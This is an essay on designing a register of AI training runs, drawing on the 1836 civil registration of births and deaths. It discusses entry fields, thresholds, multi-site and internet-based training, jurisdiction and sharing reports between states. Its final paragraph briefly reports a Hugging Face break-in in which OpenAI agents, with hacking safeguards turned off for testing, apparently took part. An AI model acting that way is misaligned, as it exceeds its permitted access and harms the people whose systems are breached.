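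A threshold of a third is too high for a register, because a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on the capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). But registering every adjustment would make the important entries hard to find among thousands of others. A floor of 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million of computing, would be a reasonable starting point. The second company would have to register its model, while a business that fine-tuned the same weights on its customer letters would not.

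Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. It takes so little computing that no compute threshold would catch it, and a merged model can have ten parents. The simplest rule would be to require an entry whenever a large developer starts using a merged model with a registered parent.

Training on another model's outputs is harder still to trace. The new model need not share any weights with its parent, so comparing the files would not reveal the connection, and its own training run may be small. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate of progress because compute from outside the final run may have contributed heavily to their abilities. The register would depend largely on the developer to declare the parent.

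The deletion entry is the least reliable because, unlike a person recorded in a burial register, a model can exist in many copies. The developer of the example run could wipe its disks in Texas, Ohio and Norway while a contractor still had a backup or a thief had a copy. If the developer had published the weights, deleting its own copies would make almost no difference. The entry should therefore state only that a named officer certifies that the developer has destroyed every copy it controls. This would still be useful if a file with the same hash turned up two years later, because officials would know that either the certificate was false or somebody else had a copy.

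## The standard entry form

An officer who reports a training run needs fixed headings to fill in, or each developer will describe its runs in its own way. Registrars of births and deaths had such headings from the start, in the schedules of the 1836 Act. Pratt's *A Collection of the Public General Statutes* prints the rule that the headings had to appear on both sides of every leaf in the register books.

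### The columns for births and deaths

After the printed entry number, the birth form had ten columns and the death form had nine.

| Column | Births | Deaths | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | When born | When died | Proof of age or death, statistics |
| Name | Name, if any | Name and surname | Identifying the person |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Identifying the person, statistics |
| Age | No | Yes | Identifying the person, statistics |
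| Father | Name and surname | No | Proof of descent |
| Mother | Name and maiden surname | No | Proof of descent |
| Occupation | Father's rank or profession | Dead person's rank or profession | Identifying the person, statistics |
| Cause of death | No | Yes | Statistics |
| Informant | Signature, description and residence | Signature, description and residence | Making someone answerable for the facts |
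| When registered | Yes | Yes | Showing late entries |
| Registrar's signature | Yes | Yes | Making the registrar answerable |
| Baptismal name, if added later | Yes | No | Keeping the name up to date |

The informant's "description" explained how that person knew the facts, with words such as "father" or "present at the death".

A death entry did not refer to the same person's birth entry. Ancestry Solutions' *Quick Reference Charts*, a guide for family historians, shows that birth certificates named the mother but death certificates of the period did not. If two women called Mary Green died at forty in the same district, a searcher could not tell from the register which was the daughter of a particular couple. Later entries for a training run can avoid this problem by repeating its run identifier.

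### Corrections and late entries

The last column of the birth form was for a name given in baptism after the child was registered. If the baptism took place within six months of registration, the parents could bring the registrar a certificate from the minister within seven days of the ceremony. The minister charged a shilling for the certificate, and the registrar charged another to add the name.

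The Act gave registrars a reason to admit mistakes, because a registrar who corrected an error within a month of discovering it escaped the Act's penalties. Suppose the registrar noticed in December 1837 that he had written 11 August instead of 10 August for the girl's birth. He would write the correct date in the margin, then sign and date the correction. Because the September quarter's copy had already gone to London, he would also have to make a separate certified copy of the wrong entry and the correction, so that the two records agreed.

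A register of training runs could use the same rule. If a developer found that its logs had missed part of a run, the office would keep the original figure and add the new one with a date. Developers would not be penalised for prompt corrections, but they would still be penalised for deliberately giving a false figure.

Under the 1836 Act, an entry made more than forty-two days after a birth could serve as evidence only if the superintendent registrar signed it as well as the registrar. After six months, the Act banned registration. The *Births and Deaths Registration Act 1874* was more practical, because it let the registrar call the people responsible to the district office up to twelve months after the birth.

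There should be no fixed cut-off for registering training runs, since officials would rather learn of a run two years late than never. The form should show the date of registration, and a senior official should countersign any late entry. New York's amending bill is a precedent for daily fines. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which described the bill before it passed, reported that the fines started at $1,000 for large developers that failed to file their disclosure statements.

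### Adding the place

The printed forms had no column for the place of a birth or death. Each register book covered one small district, so it showed roughly where the event happened, but a district could contain several parishes. On 30 June 1837, the day before registration began, the UK Parliament let the Registrar General order registrars to add the place, and made the addition part of the entry for all legal purposes.

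Lister signed the order on 3 July. Under the text given in the Registrar-General's report, registrars had to ask where the event had happened and write the parish or place under the date, in the existing column. They were "on no account" to give the parish where the parents or the dead person had lived. If the girl's mother had given birth while visiting her sister in another parish, the entry would have named the sister's parish.

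Because Lister used an existing column, registrars could keep the books they already had. His definition was also narrow enough for two registrars to give the same answer about the same birth. A form for training runs needs an equally narrow rule, based on the location of the chips and not the address of the developer's head office.

### Cause of death

The death form had a column for the cause of death, but the Act did not say how to describe a cause or require a doctor to supply it. The informant was often a relative or the occupier of the house, who might not know what the disease was. Even a registrar who was a doctor could seldom identify it from the informant's account.

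In May 1837 the heads of the three medical bodies signed a circular asking doctors to leave a written note of the cause of death with the family or the occupier, who would show it to the registrar. The column had room for about ten words, so the note was to give only the name of the disease, using the common name if it was precise enough. Lister sent the circular to every practitioner whose address he could find. He judged the results "eminently successful", but doctors could ignore the request, and Parliament did not require them to certify the cause of death until 1874.

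A later death form, printed in the Edinburgh edition of The Gazette, also had space for the length of the illness, the name of the doctor who certified the cause and the date when that doctor last saw the patient. A reader could use these details to judge how good the evidence was. Similarly, a form that records a training run's compute should also record how the developer calculated it.

Even with better notes, the central office still had thousands of different phrases to sort. Lister gave the job to William Farr, a medical man with experience of statistics. Farr's letter of May 1839, printed in the Registrar-General's report, covers 141,607 deaths from the second half of 1837. Many entries gave the cause only as "disease of the heart" or "disease of the chest". "Fit" could mean epilepsy, convulsions or apoplexy, depending on the part of the country. "Hives" usually meant chickenpox, but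 in some northern counties it meant an inflammation or a disease of the abdomen.

Farr listed a recommended name for each disease, followed by its synonyms and local names. He put epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases in one class because they varied most from place to place and could often be prevented. He sorted most other diseases by the part of the body they affected, so that even "disease of the heart" had a place. He put deaths by violence in a separate class. If a child with whooping cough died of pneumonia, Farr counted the death under whooping cough.

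Farr deliberately kept the list of causes of death short. Doctors could distinguish several diseases of the heart, but many of the returns did not, and he thought a longer list would give "an air of minute exactness which has not been obtained". He also estimated that his work might take half as long if registrars used one standard word for each cause.

Farr showed the value of numbers with a seventeenth-century example. The physician Thomas Sydenham wrote that smallpox "prevailed a little" in London in 1661, and that it was more common in 1667 and 1668 than he could remember. But the parish clerks had counted 1,246 smallpox deaths in 1661, more than the 1,196 in 1667, though fewer than the 1,987 in 1668.

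### Free text, categories and the power to change the form

Under Farr's method, the register kept the informant's words while the central office put each death into a category. If the categories were poor, a later official could re-sort the original entries. A form with only tick boxes would have lost the informant's words. A form for training runs should likewise use categories for answers that officials need to count, with a line for anything that does not fit.

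Vague answers are also a problem in modern registers of algorithms. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's register with the UK's, which covers algorithms used by central government. The UK uses one template for every kind of algorithm, with a short public summary and a longer second part, and no regulator approves the answers. China requires a different security self-assessment for each type of algorithm, and officials review it. The paper also cites critics who complain that entries in many registers are little more than general descriptions.

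The power to change the form matters as much as its first design. Lister could make regulations with a minister's approval, but they could not contradict the Act, which fixed the form's columns. He therefore needed a new law to add a place name, but could improve the answers about causes of death without changing the law because that column already existed.

A statute for training runs should list a small number of fields and let the registrar define terms and update categories, with a minister's approval and public notice, because chip models and training methods change too quickly for a legislature to keep up. Developers would reasonably worry about an unlimited power to add fields, since the registrar's office could gradually turn a short notice into an audit. A statutory limit of twenty fields would prevent that.

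### What AI proposals and laws ask for

McKernon and colleagues list the most items for an entry. Eight identify the company and the model, and a register could add twelve more, such as the number of employees and insurance cover. The rest cover the model's size, compute, training data, design, hardware, security, test results, uses and monitoring after release. The technical documentation under the EU's AI Act includes much of the same technical information, such as the model's design and number of parameters, its training data, its compute and training time, and its energy consumption. New York's disclosure statement identifies the company, its contacts and its owners, but requires no information about individual models.

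An official could check nearly everything in New York's statement against company records. McKernon and colleagues also propose some technical fields that outsiders could verify. A cloud company could confirm that it supplied the chips, and anyone could see whether the developer had published the weights. Requirements to report facts like these are also easier to enforce. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer quoted by Cybersecurity Law Report, expects New York's regulator to be strict about filing statements and paying fees, but is less sure how it will enforce vaguer standards, such as what counts as a reportable incident.

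Only the developer knows many of the other facts, including the number of active parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used at each stage. The EU's documentation and the McKernon list overlap most on these facts. McKernon and colleagues would allow an error of 10% in the reported compute and number of parameters, and 5% in the number of training tokens. For the example run, an error of four percentage points in the chips' utilisation would put the compute figure off by 10%, so the developer would need good logs.

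The remaining fields call for judgement, for example about how serious a model's risks are, whether its security is good enough, and what else people might use it for. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report the results of any tests they run, but would not require particular tests, because existing tests cannot show that a model is safe. The legal definitions also leave a lot to judgement. New York's covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and the lawyer Michael Borgia told Cybersecurity Law Report that companies can use this wording to set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

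A risk rating from one to five would have the fault Farr wanted to avoid, because one company's three might be another's five, and an official could not tell whether the models or the assessors differed. Risk assessments belong in separate reports, which should quote the run identifier so that officials can match them to the register.

### The form for the example run

The form below has fifteen fields. The developer reports fields 2 to 10 before the run starts and fields 11 to 14 when the run is complete. If the developer releases the model, it also reports field 15. The dates and the identifier are invented.

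| Field | Entry for the example run | How an official could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run identifier and date of registration | 2027-0014, 4 January 2027 | The registrar supplies both |
| 2. Developer | Legal name and company number of the California company | Company records |
| 3. Informant | Head of training, with signature | Proof of identity and position |
| 4. Start date | 11 January 2027 | Compute providers' records, approximately |
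| 5. Sites and share of chips | Texas 60%, Ohio 30%, Norway 10% | Compute providers' records or a visit |
| 6. Compute providers | Names of the three firms | The firms themselves |
| 7. Chips | 100,000 of one named model, each with a maximum of 10^15 operations a second | Compute providers' records and the manufacturer's specifications |
| 8. Planned compute | 3.0 × 10^26 operations | Comparison with the chips and planned dates |
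| 9. Parent models | None | Only the developer knows |
| 10. Types of training data | Text, images | Only the developer knows |
| 11. Completion date and outcome | 12 April 2027, in use inside the company | Only the developer knows |
| 12. Actual compute and method | 3.1 × 10^26 operations, counted from the machines | Comparison with fields 4, 7 and 11 |
| 13. Parameters and training tokens | 4 trillion parameters (1 trillion active), 34.5 trillion tokens | Comparison with field 12 |
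| 14. Hash of the final weights | A string of 64 characters | Comparison with a copy of the file |
| 15. Public name, if added later | Blank until release in October 2027 | The developer's public announcement |

Field 15 records the model's public name and works like the column for a baptismal name. Engineers may use a code name for months before the company chooses a public one, and without the public name an official could not connect the entry with the product on sale.

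An official can check several fields against one another. For the example run, the chips, dates and compute together give the utilisation of 40%. If the developer had reported compute of 0.9 × 10^26, utilisation would have been about 12%, and the official would have reason to ask why such expensive chips were used so inefficiently.

Field 13 gives a second check, because the active parameters and tokens imply 2.07 × 10^26 operations for pretraining alone. A small difference would not prove much. If the active parameters were 10% too high and the tokens 5% too high, both within the margins that McKernon and colleagues suggest, the result would be 15.5% too high. A developer could also invent a consistent set of numbers, so these checks are better at catching mistakes than careful fraud.

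The form leaves out a description of the model's design. McKernon and colleagues would ask for one detailed enough for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones, but they admit that developers may keep it vague and that new designs would soon make a fixed list of categories out of date. The form also leaves out where the training data came from and who owns the copyright. Those facts matter in other disputes, but McKernon and colleagues expect developers to resist disclosure so strongly that requiring it could delay the whole register.

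The form omits security measures because an official would learn little from a short answer, and a detailed one would help a thief. The list of owners is unnecessary where a state already collects it. Energy consumption could help officials check the compute, but they can already do that using the chips and dates.

### Burden and trade secrets

Developers could object that even fifteen fields would take time to fill in and that the answers would interest their rivals. The work would add little to the cost of a frontier run. If two people each spent two weeks on the form at $200 an hour, it would cost $32,000. The example run costs about $430 million, so the form would add less than 0.01%, roughly the cost of ten minutes of computing. These figures are illustrative, but even ten times as much work would add less than 0.1%.

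Companies should already have much of the information in their records. The greater burden may come from governments asking for it in different ways. Bradford Newman, another lawyer quoted by Cybersecurity Law Report, objects to the prospect of fifty states regulating in fifty different ways. Marian Waldmann Agarwal says companies usually prepare one baseline that meets about 90% of their obligations, then add the rest for each jurisdiction. Common definitions would therefore save more work than removing a field or two. McKernon and colleagues also suggest that countries could accept each other's registrations. They would have developers confirm or update their entries twice a year, but a register of runs could skip this because developers would report only when something happened.

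Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. A $32,000 form would add more than 2% to the cost of a derived model that took $1.4 million of computing. Small companies could file a shorter version with only the identifiers, parent models, dates, compute and hash. A government could also offset the cost. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, according to Pi and colleagues, although it does so partly to attract AI firms.

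The worry about secrets is more serious. A rival could learn from fields 12 and 13 how large the model was and how much data the developer used, which might help it plan its next run. Field 5 could help an attacker choose a target. McKernon and colleagues recommend against collecting the locations of data centres for this reason, and point out that governments do lose secrets. A 2015 breach at the US government's personnel office affected 22.1 million records.

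The form limits the damage by asking for so little that a rival could not rebuild the model from it. McKernon and colleagues support disclosing the compute providers' names and, less strongly, the number and type of chips. The form goes further than they would by also asking where the sites are, but it needs only the state or country. That is enough to show whether a run crossed a border, which an official would need to know before deciding which office should register it.

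## Where a training run takes place, and which office registers it

A birth happens at one address, and under the 1836 Act each address was to lie in one registrar's district, so one registrar was responsible for each birth. A training run can happen in several places at once. The example run uses chips in Texas, Ohio and Norway, and the people who direct it work in California. A registration law would have to define which of these places counts as the location of the run. It might also do without local offices, because there are so few frontier runs.

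### Districts and the places they missed

Lister's circular to the guardians, which the Registrar-General reprinted in 1839, asked them to make each district a single connected piece of land. A long river without a bridge or ford made a good boundary, even if it divided a parish, because the registrar had to be able to reach people. The guardians had to send a statement with their plans that the districts together covered the whole union. Each registrar then knew which births to look for, and the Registrar-General knew which registrar to ask if one was missing.

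The scheme first failed in extra-parochial places, small pieces of land that belonged to no district, so no registrar could lawfully record a birth there. In June 1837 the UK Parliament let Lister attach them to districts with the consent of the Poor Law Commissioners. He assigned all the places surrounded by a single district in one general order. Where a place bordered two or more districts, he asked which would suit its inhabitants best and assigned it separately.

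Births and deaths at sea could not be assigned to a neighbouring district, so the Act used nationality and the ship's flag in place of an address. When a child of an English parent was born on a British vessel, or an English subject died on one, the captain had to record the usual particulars and the ship's name. He signed in the registrar's column and posted a certificate to London on reaching a port in the United Kingdom, or earlier if he could. In his notice to captains, Lister explained that "English" meant natives of England and Wales, while "British" covered vessels from anywhere in the Empire.

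The Admiralty and the customs service helped Lister distribute the notice, but for the first year his office received certificates of only 13 births and 154 deaths. He left these out of the national totals because he could not tell whether they had all arrived. On land, a superintendent noticed if a registrar sent nothing for a quarter, but no one had a list of the ships that ought to have reported. American officials would face much the same difficulty with the Norwegian part of the example run, because an American statute could not require an office in Norway to register it.

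### Runs spread over several data centres

One reason to divide a run between sites is that it is hard to supply a single campus with several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites, which are linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre and located near existing gas power plants with spare capacity. It concludes that such a run is technically feasible.

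The difficulty in training across several sites is keeping the weights consistent. Usually, each group of chips processes its own batch of text, and all the groups then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. Long distances slow this exchange. Engineers can reduce the time lost by letting the chips compute while data is travelling, or by letting each site work alone for longer and combine results less often.

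Developers' tests suggest that splitting a training run between sites can slow it only slightly. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, at more than 96% of the speed it had achieved in one. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which it considers fairly achievable with existing connections between data centres. Both companies were reporting on their own technology, and their tests were modest in scale. NVIDIA used about 3,000 chips, compared with 100,000 in the example run.

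The leading developers publish much less about their largest runs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in multiple data centres, but that their number and distance apart are unclear. It also quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who said Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

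The computers that control a training run can be in a different country from the chips that perform it. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a small demonstration that joined Nvidia chips in Quebec to AMD chips in Atlanta and controlled both from ordinary computers in Frankfurt. An engineer could move the control software to another country far more easily than the chips, so its location would be a poor basis for choosing a registrar.

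Smaller developers can now work in a similar way. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes software that lets the developer Open Athena use compute "anywhere around the world". Open Athena plans to train its largest model, which has 23 billion active parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this would take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

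### Training over the internet

In all these cases one organisation coordinates the work, an arrangement that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls distributed training. In decentralised training, many separate owners contribute computers over the internet, sometimes from their homes. These runs are harder to assign to a place, but so far they have produced much smaller models.

The main obstacle to decentralized training is the speed of ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train over typical home connections if participants exchanged full corrections after every step. Under a method called DiLoCo, each participant instead trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine the results. In the INTELLECT-1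 run, participants trained separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes combining their results. The method becomes less efficient as more participants join, and going from one to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest training runs conducted over the internet at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. Runs described in 2026 are not much larger. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), about twenty participants with eight chips each trained Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports training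 a 100-billion-parameter model on single chips around the world at about 65% of data-centre speed, but calls this an early pretraining run.

A run would have to be about 20 times larger than Covenant-72B to reach 10^25 operations, and about 200 times larger to reach 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that runs conducted over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, one would pass 10^25 about a year after Covenant-72B and 10^26 within two years. Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. But it also calculates that a network matching the peak power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days.

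A law written now should therefore say who registers a run with hundreds of participants in dozens of countries. Asking each participant to report would be impractical. The *Agora* run had an organiser, Pluralis, and a small set of operator machines alongside the volunteers' computers, so a registrar could have asked Pluralis. If a project had no organiser, the next best informant would be whoever published the software and started the run.

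### Four rules for the example run

**The site of the chips.** The rule closest to the 1836 Act would have each office register the training done in its own area. The Texas and Ohio offices would both make entries, as would Norway's if it had a similar law. But if each office also applied a threshold of 10^26 operations to its own site, only the Texas office would make an entry, for 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Ohio's 9.3 × 10^25 and Norway's 3.1 × 10^25 would fall below the threshold, so the register would show only about 60% of the run's compute.

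A developer could avoid even that entry by dividing the work equally between four sites, each performing 7.8 × 10^25 operations. With 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's power study, a run of almost 2.3 × 10^27 operations could escape registration. A threshold of 10^25 would cover all three sites of the example run, but developers would still have an incentive to add more sites.

The threshold should therefore apply to the whole run, wherever the chips are. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat hardware similarly, counting any compute that works as a single system as one cluster, even if its parts are far apart. President Biden's 2023 order instead applied its threshold of 10^20 operations a second to single data centres, so the Texas site fell below it. The chips at all three sites have a combined maximum of exactly 10^20.

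If a run were registered only at the site with the most chips, the Texas office would make one entry for the whole run. But the developer would have to predict which site that would be, and the site with the most chips may not do the most work. If Ohio had half as many chips as Texas but each was three times as fast, Ohio would do more of the work.

Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because the largest site in a run could be one where the weights never change. In INTELLECT-2, a training run conducted over the internet and described by Epoch AI, the machines that wrote attempts at problems used four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights.

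If runs were registered where the developer has its headquarters, the California office would register the example run. The developer knows its address before training starts, and the officer who signs the form probably works there. The same office would also register the developer's next run, which would help it check the parent models of anything derived from the first.

Lister took the opposite approach when he told registrars to ignore where the parents lived. His rule suited a register that doctors and actuaries would use to compare the health of different places, but the location of the chips has much less effect on what a model can do. The law can also settle a location by definition, as the 1837 amending Act did when it treated a superintendent's office as inside his district even if the building stood outside it.

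Companies can choose a convenient address more easily than families could under the 1836 act, so a run should be registered where the managers who direct it work, not where the company is incorporated. This rule fails for foreign developers. If a company based in Paris rented chips in Texas, no American office would be responsible for its run.

**Any state with a connection to the model** could have jurisdiction. New York takes this approach, and a developer can hardly avoid it without giving up customers. But if every state did the same for training runs, California, Texas and Ohio could all demand a report during training, and the other 47 states, including New York, could demand one once the model was on sale nationwide.

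Courts may strike down state laws that reach so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a federal review of state AI laws. The lawyer Bradford Newman told Cybersecurity Law Report that a Commerce Department challenge to New York's law was "almost guaranteed". Newman thought one likely argument was that the law improperly burdens trade between states. That argument would be stronger against a state that required registration of a run with no chips or staff there.

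| Rule | Office for the example run | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the chips | Texas and Ohio, plus Norway if it had such a law | Officials can visit the machines | Several entries for one run |
| Site with the most chips | Texas | One entry | The largest site can change or be abroad |
| Developer's headquarters | California | Known before the run starts | Misses foreign developers |
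| Any state with a connection | Three states in training, fifty after release | Hard to avoid | Many duplicates, some of them late |

The headquarters rule looks best as the default. Developers based abroad could instead register a run with the office for the domestic site that they expect to do the most work. Runs with no obvious local office, including decentralised ones, could go straight to the central office, as certificates from ships did. The central registrar would settle doubtful cases, as Lister did when he assigned places between districts. Offices at a run's other sites could receive a notice quoting the run identifier, so that nobody mistook the same run for a second one.

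### How many runs there are

England's civil register received 847,149 entries in its first year. Excluding marriages, that was an average of about 335 for each of the 2,193 registrars. No government keeps a comparable count of training runs, so any figure for them has to be an estimate.

In 2024 the Commerce Department expected that no more than fifteen companies would have to report under its proposed rule, which is the best official clue to how many entries the register would receive. If fifteen companies each trained ten models a year with more than 10^26 operations, and each run were entered once at the start and once at completion, the register would gain 300 entries a year, slightly more than Lister expected from a district of 5,000 people. Ten models per company is probably too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations than that threshold.

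The world's supply of chips limits how many large training runs can take place in a year. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in the example run. Used only for training, at 40% utilisation, that many H100s could complete about 2,000 runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or 20,000 of 10^25. The supply has grown since then, but much of it is used to answer users' questions and run experiments. The actual number of runs above 10^26 is more likely to be in the tens than the thousands.

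Europe could carry out far fewer runs. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts Europe's operating capacity at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. On the same assumptions, that is enough for about fifteen runs of 10^26 operations a year, or 155 of 10^25. RAND's totals look low compared with Epoch AI's worldwide figure and may leave out some hardware. Even if Europe had five times this capacity, one office could register every run.

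### Whether local registrars would help

There would be too few entries to justify a network of local offices, so the case for one depends on what local officials might know. The Victorian registrar could learn of a birth from neighbours. His modern equivalent could learn about a data centre from the planning department, which sees the drawings, and the electricity company, which knows how much power the operator has requested. A nearby official could also visit to check that the building exists and that the chips have arrived.

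Much of this information can already be gathered remotely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database updated in November 2026, uses satellite images and permits to track the construction, power use and computing capacity of large sites. Epoch AI has even estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. A national office could use the same methods and also demand documents, which Epoch AI cannot do.

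Local knowledge may become more valuable as developers split training runs across several sites. A campus that draws several gigawatts is easy to see from above, but twenty smaller buildings look much like any other data centres. Each would still need a grid connection. According to RAND, electricity companies are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one large one, and in Europe the applications can go through different national queues at the same time. An official who saw only one of those queues could not tell how large the whole project was.

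Local offices can also be useful for other tasks. For the next census, Parliament's *An Act for taking an Account* had the registrars divide their districts into smaller areas and list people qualified to do the count. Officials who knew the data centres in their area could similarly help with power planning or security.

The stronger argument against local registrars is the shortage of people who can do the work. Checking an entry means reading training logs and judging whether a utilisation figure is plausible, and AI companies pay well for those skills. If each of the fifty states hired two people to handle a national total of 300 entries a year, each person would check three. A team of twelve in one office would check 25 each and would soon learn what a normal run looks like. Lister could use relieving officers and shopkeepers because copying a name and a date required no technical training.

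### Who could do the job

Data-centre operators are closest to the machines. They could log each large job and send a certificate to the central office, as captains did under the 1836 act. But the developer is the operator's customer, and sometimes the two are the same company. The clergy's marriage returns showed the weakness of letting people register events they had conducted themselves. Operators would be more useful as witnesses whose reports the registrar could compare with the developer's. Sastry and colleagues also discuss reports from both cloud providers and developers.

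In the EU, developers already notify the Commission directly, so a national office that received the report first would mostly add delay. National authorities would still have better access to permits and grid applications. They could send the Commission details of new sites each quarter and visit a site when the Commission asked. This arrangement would matter most if Europe followed the plan RAND describes and pooled clusters too small for frontier training on their own, because a single training run would then cross several borders.

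The United States has no federal office with this duty, so a state might have to start the register. New York has a new office with a registration portal, and the developers pay for it. Its parent department is an experienced regulator, which the lawyer Michael Borgia described to Cybersecurity Law Report as one of the country's most ambitious and aggressive in technology. Under the headquarters rule, however, most entries would go to California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. A California office would then do most of a national registrar's work without any power to inspect the chips in Texas. A federal office could both register the runs and inspect the chips, with one named contact in each state that has a large data centre.

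## Combining local registers into a national one, and who may read it

A single federal office could register every American training run, but Congress has not created one. If several states start registers first, somebody will have to combine their reports. The General Register Office could bind its quarterly copies together because each birth belonged to one district. A national office for training runs would first have to work out which reports describe the same run.

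### Matching reports about one run

Suppose Texas, Ohio and Norway each keep a register, and each reports the whole example run. A clerk who added up the reports would count three runs and 9.3 × 10^26 operations. A clerk who matched them by the run identifier, 2027-0014, would correctly count one run and 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the offices follow different rules, the total can be wrong in other ways.

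| What the three offices report | Simple sum | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Each reports the whole run | 3 runs, 9.3 × 10^26 | 1 run, 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Each reports its own site | 3 runs, 3.1 × 10^26 | 1 run, 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Texas reports the whole run, the others their own sites | 3 runs, 4.3 × 10^26 | 1 run, 3.1 × 10^26 |

Each report should therefore give two figures, one for the whole run and one for the chips in that office's area. The national office can then check the total against the site figures. If the Texas office reports 1.86 × 10^26 and the Ohio office 0.93 × 10^26, but nothing arrives from Norway, the national office can see that a tenth of the run is missing. It could not compel a Norwegian office to reply, so getting that figure would depend on an agreement between governments.

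Only one office should issue identifiers, or Texas and Ohio might give the same run different numbers. Without a shared number, officials would have to match reports by developer and start date, which would often be ambiguous. If a company starts ten runs a year at random times, each has about a 16% chance of starting in the same week as another.

A check digit would catch most typing mistakes. Under the method that publishers used for ten-digit book numbers, the example run's number would become 2027-0014-3. An official who typed 2027-0041-3 would get an error, because the check digit for 2027-0041 is 0.

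Even correctly matched reports can lead to double counting. The example run has a start entry with planned compute of 3.0 × 10^26 operations and a completion entry with actual compute of 3.1 × 10^26, and adding them would wrongly give 6.1 × 10^26. National totals should use only the completion entries and, for a derived model, count only the new training. The second company, which spent 2 × 10^24 operations improving the example model, would correctly report 3.12 × 10^26 for the finished model, but 3.1 × 10^26 of that is already in the first company's entry.

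The English timetable would be too slow. If local offices followed the dates Lister set for the first copies in 1837, the national office would receive the example run's start entry around 20 May, more than five weeks after the run had ended. Local offices should forward each entry within a working day. At the end of each quarter, they could send a signed list of every identifier they had handled, or a certificate that there were none, so that the national office could check that no entries were missing.

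### When two reports disagree

Suppose Texas gives the run's total as 3.1 × 10^26 operations and Ohio gives 2.3 × 10^26. The gap is about 26%, more than the 10% error in reported compute that McKernon and colleagues would allow, so the national office has to investigate.

It should first check the dates. By about 18 March the run would have used 2.3 × 10^26 operations, so Ohio may have recorded an interim count. If both figures are final, it should next check the compute providers' records. They show 216 million chip-hours, which at full speed would be 7.8 × 10^26 operations. The Texas figure implies that the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, and the Ohio figure implies 30%. Both are plausible, so the records cannot show which figure is correct.

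The office would then write to the officer who signed for the developer, since both local offices got their figures from the developer. Until the answer arrives, the register should show both figures and mark the total as provisional. The office should not average the figures, because nobody reported the average, 2.7 × 10^26. If one figure were above a legal threshold and the other below it, officials should treat the run as above the threshold, because otherwise a developer could escape a duty by giving inconsistent answers. The developer's correction would go to every office that held the entry, with the date and the old figure still visible.

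Disagreements between reports are annoying, but they can reveal that a company gave different offices different figures. If nobody compared the reports, a company could use this method to stay below the offices' thresholds.

The correspondence should be manageable. Lister's office sent about 14,000 letters about 847,149 entries in its first year. At that rate, 300 entries a year would lead to about five letters. Entries for training runs are more technical than entries for births and may raise more queries, but even ten times as many would mean about one letter a week.

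### Publishing totals without revealing a company's figures

A national office could publish the number of runs started, completed and abandoned each quarter, with the total compute. Lister could publish his totals freely because they covered hundreds of thousands of families, but a total that covers only a handful of developers can reveal confidential figures. If only two companies completed runs in a quarter, and the office published a total of 5.0 × 10^26 operations, the developer of the example run could subtract its own 3.1 × 10^26 and learn that its rival had used 1.9 × 10^26.

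Statistical agencies often deal with this by withholding totals that have fewer than three contributors. The register could do the same, and combine any quarter that has too few contributors with the next one. New York has a similar problem with safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a yearly report, starting in January 2028, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents, and it forbids the office to include anything that would compromise trade secrets. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, the office may not be able to say much about them safely.

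### Sharing reports between states

States can begin to exchange information before a national office exists. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel to other states. The proposal responds to the risk from models that companies use only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block dangerous hacking so that it could test its agents. Most of those agents ran on an unreleased model, which had no release documents from which other states could have learned about it.

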